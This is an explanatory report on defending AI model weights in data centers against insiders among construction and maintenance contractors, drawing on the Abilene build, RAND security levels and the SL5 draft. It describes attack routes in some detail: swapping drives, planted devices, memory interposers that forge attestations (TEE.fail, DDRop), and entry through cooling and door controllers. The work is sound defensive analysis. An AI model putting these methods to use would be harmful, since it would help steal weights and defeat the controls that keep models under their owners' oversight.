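# Protecting AI model weights from insiders among construction and maintenance contractors

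## Model weights and the workers who build and service data centers

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models secret and store them in data centers, buildings full of servers that need a great deal of power and cooling. Thousands of electricians, pipefitters, laborers and drivers help build each one. Most of them work for subcontractors and leave when their part is done. A smaller number of outside technicians come back to service the equipment once it is running.

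Security specialists use "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access to a site or system who misuses it, knowingly or under pressure. The term covers an electrician who misuses a site badge as well as the more familiar example of an engineer who misuses a password. What a construction or maintenance worker could expose depends first on where the weights are and who gets near them.

### Why a copy is worth stealing, and where the copies are

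RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, set out the case for guarding weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Building a comparable model from scratch takes vast computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

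Theft also limits the owner's control over how the model is used. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse a request or close an account, but it cannot do this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The lasting copy of a model's weights in a data center is a set of files in storage, several terabytes for a large model, which the company can keep encrypted. To run the model, servers read the files into their own memory and pass them to the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. The weights have to be readable there while the chip computes with them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for chips that decrypt data only inside the accelerator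 and for tamper protection around the memory that holds the unencrypted data.

A very large model does not fit on one chip, so servers split its weights across many. A company with many users runs many copies of the model at once, so the number of places to guard grows with the number of users. All of these places are in the data hall, the room that holds the servers. The surrounding power, cooling and office areas hold no weights, but cables, pipes and control systems run from them into the hall.

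### One campus from bare ground to operation

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, shows which workers enter at each stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024. The first crews on a site like this operate excavators, haul gravel, pave roads and pour concrete. The first server racks reached Abilene a year later, so these crews worked without any servers nearby.

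Steel erectors, panel installers, roofers and glaziers follow. Engineering News-Record's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* describes how crews used prefabricated wall panels to enclose each of the first two buildings in under eight weeks. Every building has four data halls of 106,000 square feet, joined by a central utility hall, and each data hall has room for 500 racks. The builders made the halls as alike as they could. The project lead at DPR Construction, one of the main contractors, said that someone who takes 20 steps into a hall has seen all of it. This uniformity speeds construction, but it also means that a worker who has learned the layout of one hall can find their way around the other 31.

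Power and cooling take the most labor. Electricians lay underground conduit and connect the equipment that feeds the racks, while pipefitters, welders and insulators build the chilled-water system. DPR's own crews install drywall, doors, door hardware and low-voltage wiring. Low-voltage work usually includes cameras and badge readers. A hall takes about ten months from start to power-on. Most of these people work in the data hall itself, before the servers are installed.

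Construction workers can find themselves working near the servers once the racks arrive. Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering racks in June 2025, and according to Epoch AI, interior work on the first building was not due to finish until September. Server installers and finishing trades therefore probably shared the building that summer. The cooling system also brings plumbers close to the servers. According to Converge Digest, Abilene uses direct-to-chip liquid cooling, which pipes coolant to the processors, so the plumbing extends into the racks, whereas in a hall cooled only by air it can stop at the edge of the room.

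Next, technicians test the power and cooling systems under load, while electricians, controls specialists and the equipment makers' engineers work among the racks to fix what fails. The developer can wait to load any weights until testing is over, which makes the order of work a security control. Tight schedules make that order harder to keep. Occupational Health & Safety's *Technical Report Details Safety Risks in Data Center Construction* (2026) covers an analysis by Joe Proulx, a compliance specialist, who found that builders often compress the phases between steel erection and commissioning, so that different trades work in the same space at the same time. At Abilene, the first building went into operation around late September 2025 and the last two, by Epoch AI's estimate, around November 2026, so operating data halls stood beside construction sites for more than a year.

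The workforce shrinks once construction ends. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that large data centers often employ dozens to a few hundred people in operation, in some cases fewer than a tenth of the number who built them. Meta's *One Year In* (2025), about the company's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, lists electricians, heating and cooling specialists, server and network technicians, security staff and engineers among more than 500 expected permanent jobs. Outside firms typically supply cleaners and the technicians who service generators, chillers and fire systems. Their visits are short, but the weights are present when they come. A chiller mechanic may never enter the data hall, but an electrician who services the power distribution inside it works within reach of the racks, and a server technician opens the machines as part of the job.

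### How many people, and for how long

The construction workforce at the Abilene data center campus grew larger than forecast. Engineering News-Record counted 2,785 crew members in late July 2025 and gave an expected peak of nearly 5,000. Within months, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, the campus's developer, Crusoe, thanked 7,000 tradespeople who came to the site "every day". *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), written for Oracle, reports "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date" and nearly 20 million hours of work. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), a TIME investigation, attributes a figure of about 8,000 people to Oracle.

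Other sites are on the same scale. Meta had supported 3,700 construction workers at Richland Parish by December 2025 and expected a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. After Meta enlarged the project, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* put the expected peak at 7,500. Oracle (2026) reported more than 2,700 construction workers at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, with one crew working ten-and-a-half-hour days, six days a week. An operator that sizes its badge office or vetting budget to the first forecast is likely to run short.

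Oracle's figures of 20 million hours and 8,000 people average 2,500 hours each, which suggests a stay of roughly 42 weeks at the 60 hours a week that one Abilene electrician described to Chow. If 8,000 is the most workers present at one time, rather than everyone who ever came, then more people passed through and the average stay was shorter. Stays also varied widely. Crews at Abilene moved from one finished hall to the next and could stay for the whole build, whereas a truck driver who delivered electrical components came several times but stayed only to unload.

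Few of these workers are known locally. The electrical contractor Rosendin had about 1,800 craft workers at Abilene at its peak, and its president said the firm's West Texas crews came from 37 states (Bernstein, 2026, *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*). Contractors recruit this widely because workers are scarce. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that US construction needs about 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027 (Snape, 2026, *Why insurers are watching the workforce behind AI data center construction*). Electricians and cooling specialists are among the hardest to find, and an insurance executive told Snape that contractors in those trades are having to bring in people new to the industry. *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market* (Daily Journal of Commerce,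 2026) describes a survey in which 87% of construction firms had openings for hourly craft workers.

The trade group's estimate deserves some caution because its members are the ones hiring, but the survey also indicates a shortage. The shortage matters for security because a contractor who cannot fill a crew has little reason to reject an applicant over a doubtful answer, and an electrician with three job offers has little reason to wait six weeks for a clearance.

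### Who answers for whom

OpenAI does not own the Abilene buildings or the chips in them. Oracle owns the chips. A joint venture of Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, is responsible for the construction, on a campus named after another company, Lancium. Crusoe hired three prime contractors: DPR, Rosendin and the mechanical contractor Southland. DPR manages 60 subcontractors, and the other two have another 30 between them. Roughly five agreements separate OpenAI from a pipe insulator at one of those subcontractors: AI developer with cloud company, cloud company with site owner, owner with prime contractor, prime contractor with subcontractor, and subcontractor with worker.

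On most projects a single general contractor hires the electrical and mechanical firms and is responsible for them. At Abilene the three prime contractors report directly to the owner, which Bernstein's sources credit for much of the speed. It also means that three companies, rather than one, bring people onto the site. Engineering News-Record's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* describes a "tangled web of accountability" on projects with several general contractors. The article is about safety training, but responsibility for knowing who is on site would be divided in the same way.

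Each party in the contracting chain mostly knows only the party next to it. Souders wrote that the construction employers at Abilene must verify that their workers are eligible for employment, so the contractors do the check and hold the paperwork. The check covers only the right to work in the United States. One electrician told Chow that there were undocumented workers on the site. Crusoe replied that it hires only people authorized to work in the country, but contractors employ most of the workforce, so the reply does not show whether the electrician was right. Non-disclosure agreements, which are common on these projects, make it even harder for anyone outside the chain to find out.

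The AI developer may not be involved when construction starts. Data Center Dynamics reports that the original plan was for Oracle to lease the first Abilene site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, an adjacent extension meant for OpenAI and Oracle reportedly drew interest from Nvidia and Meta before Microsoft acquired it. A company that takes over a half-built campus inherits a workforce that others admitted, under rules it did not write. It can ask for rosters and vetting records by contract, but those records exist only if others decided a year earlier to keep them.

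### Kinds of insider

The reasons why a worker might cause harm differ, and so do the controls that could stop it.

- A **planted** insider takes the job in order to get access. RAND calls this candidate placement. Fast hiring through many small firms makes it easier.
- A **recruited** insider was an ordinary worker until someone offered money or another inducement.
- A **coerced** insider acts under threat, for example of exposure, of debt or of harm to relatives.
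- A **disgruntled** insider acts on a grievance, with no outside sponsor.
- A **careless** insider props a door open, lends a badge or plugs in an infected laptop. Such a person means no harm and fits the definition of an insider only loosely, but the opening is there for others to use.

A background check done before a worker starts can find only what is already true of that person. It has some chance of catching a planted worker with a false history, but almost no chance of catching someone whom a foreign intelligence service approaches months into the job. Carelessness is probably the most common of the five insider risks on any large site, and background checks don't measure it.

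### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also supplied the scale that AI companies and policy writers now use for weight security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely thwart | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority |
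| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

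SL3 is the first level whose definition includes insiders. RAND explicitly excludes them from the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL2 calls for guards, authorized entry and a visitor log, but a company that meets only SL2 is not claiming to withstand a dishonest electrician who is authorized to enter.

Even at SL3, RAND is chiefly concerned with insiders who are employees. The main remedies are to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights and to harden the software they work through. Trade workers fall under other provisions, such as routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices and a requirement to monitor and secure the full supply chain, down to "the air conditioners". RAND's benchmark does not list supervised physical access for everyone until SL5.

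The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts. The experts broadly shared the worry about insiders, but they differed widely in their estimates of how feasible it would be to break in physically, attack the supply chain or recruit staff. These categories matter most for construction and maintenance. Because of this disagreement, the scale is more reliable as a set of terms for discussing security than as a measurement of it.

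RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort, was founded in March 2025 to make that level achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project of the institute, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, with participants from AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and government. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1 of its standard, a preliminary, nonbinding draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The acknowledgments list security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not amount to an endorsement.

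The paper is mainly concerned with an AI company close to automating its own research, whose models a rival state would badly want. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attack, it proposes that only people with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter areas that process or store protected information without an escort, and that even then two people must be present.

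The work on Security Level 5 (SL5) was published early because data centers take a long time to build. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A single data hall at Abilene took ten months to build. A company that decides after its data center is finished will be too late to choose who poured the floors, ran the cables and hung the doors.

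## What physical access to a data center can expose

A person inside a data center can carry out a storage drive, leave behind a device that acts later, tap the connections between chips, or get into the computer network through the systems that run the cooling, power and doors. Pulling a drive takes almost no technical skill, while tapping the connections between chips takes considerable skill and a few minutes inside an open server. Hardware makers offer some defense against all four, but the quality varies a lot.

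Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a secret key can read it, does not by itself stop someone with physical access. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on weight security, treats it as one of several obstacles an attacker has to get past, and he described one way past it in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Every computation has physical side effects, such as heat, noise and power draw, which can reveal what the computer is working on. For example, RSA, a common encryption method, uses a different amount of electricity to square a number than to multiply two numbers, so someone who records the electricity use over time can work out the secret key within minutes. This attack is well over a decade old and engineers know to design against it, but an electrician is one of the few people with a good reason to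 attach a meter to a server's power supply.

The weights are readable while a chip computes with them, so someone who can reach the right part of a running machine may not need to break the encryption.

### Taking out a drive

In most servers, the storage drives slide out from the front so that a technician can replace a failed one without switching the machine off. Anyone who can stand at the rack unobserved can remove a drive the same way. Failed drives on a shelf or in a disposal bin are even easier to take, because a cleaner can reach them and nobody may notice for weeks that one is gone.

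One drive does not necessarily hold a whole model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes AI storage as several tiers, from disks inside individual servers to large shared stores. Shared stores usually spread each file over many drives, so a thief would have to take several and know which ones. A disk inside a single server is an easier target because it may hold a complete working copy.

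Encryption at rest protects well against this kind of theft. The system encrypts everything it writes to the drive, so a thief without the key gets only scrambled data. The protection therefore depends on key custody, meaning where the key is stored and who can use it. If the key is on the same server as the drive, someone who takes the whole server gets both. A better design keeps the key in separate hardware that uses it on request but never gives it out. Thiergart and colleagues call for a dedicated key store inside each accelerator that the rest of the server cannot read. They also call for two authorized people to approve any operation on the keys that protect the weights, for example by splitting the secret so that neither person holds all of it.

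Drives also leave data centers for legitimate reasons. Failed drives go back to the manufacturer under warranty, and operators remove old drives when they replace equipment. The operator can first delete the encryption key to make the data unreadable, but this works only if encryption was on from the beginning and no copy of the key survives. Crushing or shredding the drive does not depend on either condition. It is best done on site, because sending intact drives to a shredding plant puts them in the hands of another contractor. Someone also has to check the serial numbers of the destroyed drives against the list of installed ones, because otherwise a stolen drive could be recorded as shredded.

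### One terabyte, by cable or in a pocket

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. RAND counted this size as an advantage for the defender, since a very large file is easier to notice or block on its way out. To exploit this, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in an isolated part of the network, which they call a Weight Enclave, and using hardware to limit how much data can leave it each second. The limit holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected.

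If a data center limits outbound traffic to 1 megabyte a second, leaking a terabyte of model weights over the network takes about 11.6 days, and the attacker needs the whole link for all of that time. That limit still allows roughly 200,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for a lot of legitimate work. But someone with physical access can carry the whole terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. Filling the drive takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, and a thief who takes a drive that already holds the weights can skip that step.

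The 11.6-day figure depends on assumptions that favor the defender. A thief who accepts a rougher copy, at half a byte per parameter, needs only 5.8 days. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own link, an attacker who controls all ten can send a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to choose their own number based on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They note that the method fails if the model is not much larger than the output that has to leave. To reduce that output, they suggest measures such as stripping the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

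If the drive is encrypted, the thief in this example also needs the key to read the terabyte of data on it. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so it would cross the capped link in about 32 millionths of a second, and the bandwidth limit does not protect it. It could also be carried out on a slip of paper. A stolen drive stays usable for years, so the thief can take the key later, when it may be less closely guarded. Encryption therefore means guarding 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, which is a real gain only if the key stays inside hardware that cannot export it.

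The bandwidth limit also means that a company moving weights between sites will have people carrying them on drives. Under the draft, any transfer out of an enclave that is too big for the link has to go on encrypted physical media.

### Leaving a device behind

A planted device turns a short visit into lasting access. Nevo's example was a USB cable, sold for $180, with hidden electronics that let an attacker use radio to control the computer it is plugged into. He was sure that someone at a technology company would use such a cable if it turned up on the supply shelf, although he had seen no report of a real case. Leaving it there takes a few seconds and no skill, because the manufacturer has already done the technical work.

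Some devices for stealing weights have to go inside a server. Most trade workers have no chance to install one, but technicians who open servers do, as does anyone who handles the machines in transit. A worker in an unfinished hall has no server to tamper with, but can hide a device in a wall or above a ceiling. That device would need a power source and would have to survive months of construction and testing before there was anything to steal.

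Hardware can be designed to reject a planted device. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that accept only firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a chip) with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. These accelerators would also record what they loaded at startup, so that altered firmware would show up. Operators can similarly block unknown devices on a server's ports.

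The other approach is to stop a planted device from transmitting data by radio. The draft bans wireless equipment in protected areas and calls for shielded racks around the systems that process the weights. The shielding must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A device planted in such a rack would have to send its data by wire, where the bandwidth limit applies. But technicians have to open the rack door, and the shielding doesn't work while it is open.

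Startup checks examine software, so they miss an added circuit board that has no software of its own and only records the signals on a wire, storing the data until someone collects it. Finding such a board takes a physical search at handover and, later, an inspection of the tools and parts that technicians bring in.

### Reading data between chips

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper about hiding model weights in accelerator memory, explains why weights in use are an unusually steady target. They stay in that memory for as long as the service runs, in large unbroken blocks that the chip reads repeatedly in a predictable order. The paper also cites an earlier attack, Hermes, in which researchers reconstructed a neural network without loss just by recording the traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its accelerators.

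To record signals from a connector inside a data center server, a person has to open the server, attach equipment to the connector and put the machine back into service without anyone asking why. Interpreting the recorded signals takes much more skill, but an expert can do that somewhere else.

Chip makers' main defense is confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine while it is in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators with an Intel processor. The processor's TDX feature encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical server with others. The operator's software never holds the keys. The links between the processor and the accelerators, and between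 the accelerators themselves, also carry encrypted data.

A remote customer also needs proof that these protections are on. The system provides it through attestation, a cryptographic proof of a machine's identity and of the software it has loaded. The processor and the accelerator each sign such a proof with a key that traces back to the chip maker. In the system described, the accelerator releases the keys for its encrypted session only after both proofs pass verification. An AI company can likewise send the decryption key for its weights only to machines with a valid attestation. This scheme depends on attestations being very hard to forge.

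### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, two groups of researchers published four attacks that defeat confidential computing with cheap hardware. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. KU Leuven announced the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes both Battering RAM and WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. The WireTap researchers extended their method to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers behind Battering RAM also worked on the latest attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

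| Attack | Disclosed | Server memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 (older) | Up to $1,000 | Readable data from protected memory on Intel servers |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
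| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 (current) | $159 in parts | Forged Intel attestations; the memory of a protected virtual machine |

The three attacks from 2025 exploit the servers' deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same scrambled result for the same data at the same memory address. An eavesdropper who sees a scrambled block again knows that the original data has repeated too, and can gradually build a dictionary that maps scrambled blocks to their real values. WireTap and TEE.fail work this way. Battering RAM instead interferes with the memory by making two addresses lead to the same physical location.

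TEE.fail matters most for AI because Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads on unprotected hardware that passed Nvidia's confidential computing checks. They took an attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date, which let them sign false attestations for machines with no protection. They combined these with an Nvidia attestation from a different computer, which they found they could present as their own. Earlier work had put the cost of an interposer setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

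DDRop exploits a different gap. The processor's memory is encrypted, but the processor cannot verify that the contents are current. The interposer drops selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data that an attacker chose. On Intel's TDX, the researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original state, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), that result holds only in TDX's default mode. The forged attestation also works in the stricter optional mode. The Blackwell benchmarking paper, published a month before DDRop, lists replay of old data among the kinds of tampering the hardware detects.

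The researchers did not read weights out of an accelerator in any of the four attacks. The interposers fit between the processor and its removable memory modules, but an accelerator's memory is usually sealed in the same package as the chip, leaving no slot for an interposer. The attacks threaten weights less directly. If a company sends its decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation, an attacker who can forge an attestation can request the key.

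Besides access to the rack, the attacks require control of the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes this requirement for TEE.fail, which it says took three minutes of work. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume the same, and name "rogue technicians, sysadmins, or contractors with server rack access" as people who could install the interposer. A pipefitter who installed one without an accomplice would get nothing, so the realistic threat is a technician working with a hacker or with a dishonest administrator at the cloud company. Confidential computing should handle this threat, since it is sold as a way to run software without trusting whoever runs the servers.

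### Vendors' replies and partial fixes

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix for TEE.fail. Intel wrote in a short announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

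The vendors' position is reasonable, since they documented the exclusion before the attacks and designed these server features for data centers where the operator handles physical security. But the operator of a large AI data center gives much of the physical work to contractors. An AI company that buys confidential computing to avoid trusting the people around the servers still has to trust everyone who can open them, including contractors.

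Software updates can't fix the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors through microcode, the low-level code that a chip maker can update after sale. An older version of Intel's SGX, a feature that protects parts of a program, varied its encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that stronger protection to cover the terabyte or so that servers needed. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its next server processors and concentrate on TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop defeated.

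Vendors and researchers are trying to prove who owns a machine, which ordinary attestation does not cover. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. His team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

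Sakurai proposes that the owner sign a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. A customer checks that the number in the attestation matches one on the owner's list, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers. These certificates make it much harder to pass off a server in someone's garage as one in a guarded data center.

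Checking attestations against a list of approved machines does little against a contractor. Sakurai's design explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines, on the grounds that the organization is responsible for its physical security. If a technician extracts a key from one of those machines, the machine's identity number is already on the approved list, so forged attestations would pass. The owner can cancel the certificate quickly without waiting for the chip maker, but only after it learns that someone opened the server.

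### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI hardware in March 2026, six months before DDRop. They write that vendors' threat models, which list the attacks their products should withstand, exclude physical attacks. They add that Blackwell accelerators rely on the confidential computing features of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Defeating the processor's protection, as the interposer attacks do, therefore also weakens the accelerator's.

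Their remedy is an accelerator that can defend itself even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Besides the key store and signed firmware, it would have:

- an identity that the manufacturer builds into the chip, so that one accelerator can verify another before they exchange data;
- control over its own memory, so that it can deny access to the server's main processor whatever software that processor runs;
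- encryption on every link to another accelerator;
- attestation that does not depend on the server around it;
- a check that every program carries a valid signature before it runs;
- tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted, including the computing cores.

Tamper protection is the item most relevant to someone with tools. It uses sensors or coatings to detect when a person opens, drills or probes a chip, and often a circuit that then erases the chip's secrets. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organization. Vendors already sell such protection for other markets. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to a press release on TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Those chips go into equipment used outside data centers, where the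 maker expects an enemy to get hold of the hardware. Buyers of AI accelerators have not yet expected this in data centers and have mostly asked for speed.

Even if the accelerator runs only signed programs, an attacker might combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. The draft suggests having the accelerator also check the order of operations, or restricting it to larger blocks of code verified as a whole. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, checks the order and doesn't require the customer to trust the server's main processor.

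Most of this has to be built into the chip before the manufacturer finalizes the design, so a company that wants it in 2028 should already be negotiating. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They also want buyers to test a sample of each delivery to confirm that the chips run only signed code and block the server from accessing their memory.

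### Getting in through the cooling, power or door systems

A chiller mechanic can reach a computer without touching a server, because small industrial controllers run the pumps, breakers and fans. Other controllers operate the badge-locked doors. Operators often link these controllers to the networks that manage the servers so that they can match cooling and power to the computing load. Liquid cooling makes the link more useful because it puts leak and temperature sensors inside the racks.

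The attack requires physical access only to a plant room, an electrical room or a cabinet beside a door, all outside the data hall. Controls technicians routinely connect laptops to the controllers there. Getting from a controller to the weights is much harder and takes a skilled network intruder, but the intruder can work remotely once the connection exists. If the laptop carries malicious software, the technician may not know about the intrusion. The door system is also a target in itself, because whoever controls it can open the data hall and alter the record of who went in.

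In NIST's July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data center into functional zones, using supercomputers as their model. Administrators configure servers, storage and networks from the management zone, and an intruder who came in through the cooling system would probably head there. The draft also covers threats to the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's circuit board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. NIST is leaving the building, its power and cooling controls and the people who work on them to a related project, so the draft covers little of the places where most trade workers spend their time.

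The main defense is to keep the building controls separate from the network that holds the weights. If no cable or radio link joins them, an attacker who takes over a chiller can overheat the servers but cannot use it to copy anything from them. Thiergart and colleagues require this kind of isolation from outside networks. They also want filtered power so that nobody can read the machines' activity from the supply lines, a risk Nevo described. They have not settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression where several protected areas share them.

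Cutting every data link between the servers and the cooling plant is inconvenient, because the plant works better with temperature readings from the servers. One compromise is a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Temperature readings can go out to the cooling plant, but no command can come back. Other data could still leak out through the link, so an operator would want to cap its data rate at the small amount the readings need.

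RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for data centers that run finished models but do not train them. Data diodes are central to the design, which divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for passing data between them. RAND had judged SL5 out of reach two years earlier, but it now considers that such a facility could meet that level with proven technology and that work on one could begin immediately.

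The design achieves its security by giving up things that a commercial data center depends on. Its software is fixed, it has few outside connections, and very few people can get near the machines. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it would not suit general use. Abilene's builders can't restrict physical access this tightly while thousands of people are still working on the site. Even in a finished building, failed parts wait longer for repair when technicians are kept away from the servers, so the operator has to buy spare capacity to cover them.

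## Breaches, thefts and sabotage by contractors

No theft of model weights by a construction or maintenance worker appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. Large AI data centers are new, so most of the evidence about how such workers misuse their access comes from nuclear sites, a chip maker, a bank and a chain of stores. In each case, what the worker could reach, which checks the worker had passed and how anyone found out matter more here than the size of the loss, because they indicate which control might have stopped the act.

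### Secrets carried or photographed out

Roy Oakley helped dismantle a closed uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as an employee of Bechtel Jacobs, the US Department of Energy's main cleanup contractor at the site. He was a laborer and escort, according to the plea agreement cited in Dark Reading's *Former Energy Worker Admits Trying To Sell Nuclear Secrets* (2009), though reporters called him a janitor. CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts* reports that he held a moderate security clearance and that part of his job was to accompany other contractors' employees as they took the plant apart. So the government had checked him, and his employer relied on him to watch other people.

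In 2006 Oakley was supposed to break up some of the enrichment hardware, but he smuggled out six pieces intact, including three four-inch tubes from the barriers that separate uranium in the gaseous diffusion process. The United States no longer used the technology but still kept it secret because another country could use it. Oakley then called the French embassy in Washington and French consulates in Atlanta and Chicago, offering to sell the parts. The French turned him down and told the FBI. In January 2007 he handed the parts to an undercover agent for $200,000 in cash, and he later received a six-year sentence.

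The indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2007), dates the theft from about October 17, 2006, so Oakley had the parts for roughly three months. Gerald Boyd, who managed the Energy Department's Oak Ridge office, said the investigation demonstrated "the strength of our system". His own department reached a harsher conclusion three years later. In a release reprinted as ElectricNet's *Department Of Energy Cites Bechtel Jacobs For Classified Information Security* (2010), it cited the contractor for lacking an effective, integrated security system and for leaving out classification markings. The contractor's self-assessments had also failed to find any of these problems. The department proposed a penalty of $562,500. (The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Bechtel Jacobs*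 (2010) puts the theft in October 2009, which must be a mistake, since Oakley had pleaded guilty that January.)

Oakley's clearance did not prevent the theft, and an escort would not have helped much because he was one of the escorts. Counting the pieces probably would have helped. If a second person had watched the destruction of each piece and signed for it against a list, Oakley would have had to account for six missing pieces. Data centers can do the same by checking the serial numbers of shredded drives.

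The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC lost secrets to a supplier's employee who no longer had access himself. Chen Li-ming had been an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells TSMC manufacturing equipment. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that he repeatedly asked two former colleagues for confidential information between 2023 and 2025. He wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

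The two engineers opened internal files on their work laptops, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's report *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database he wanted, so he borrowed the account and password of a colleague who did not know why he wanted them. He sent Chen Li-ming photographs for about a year.

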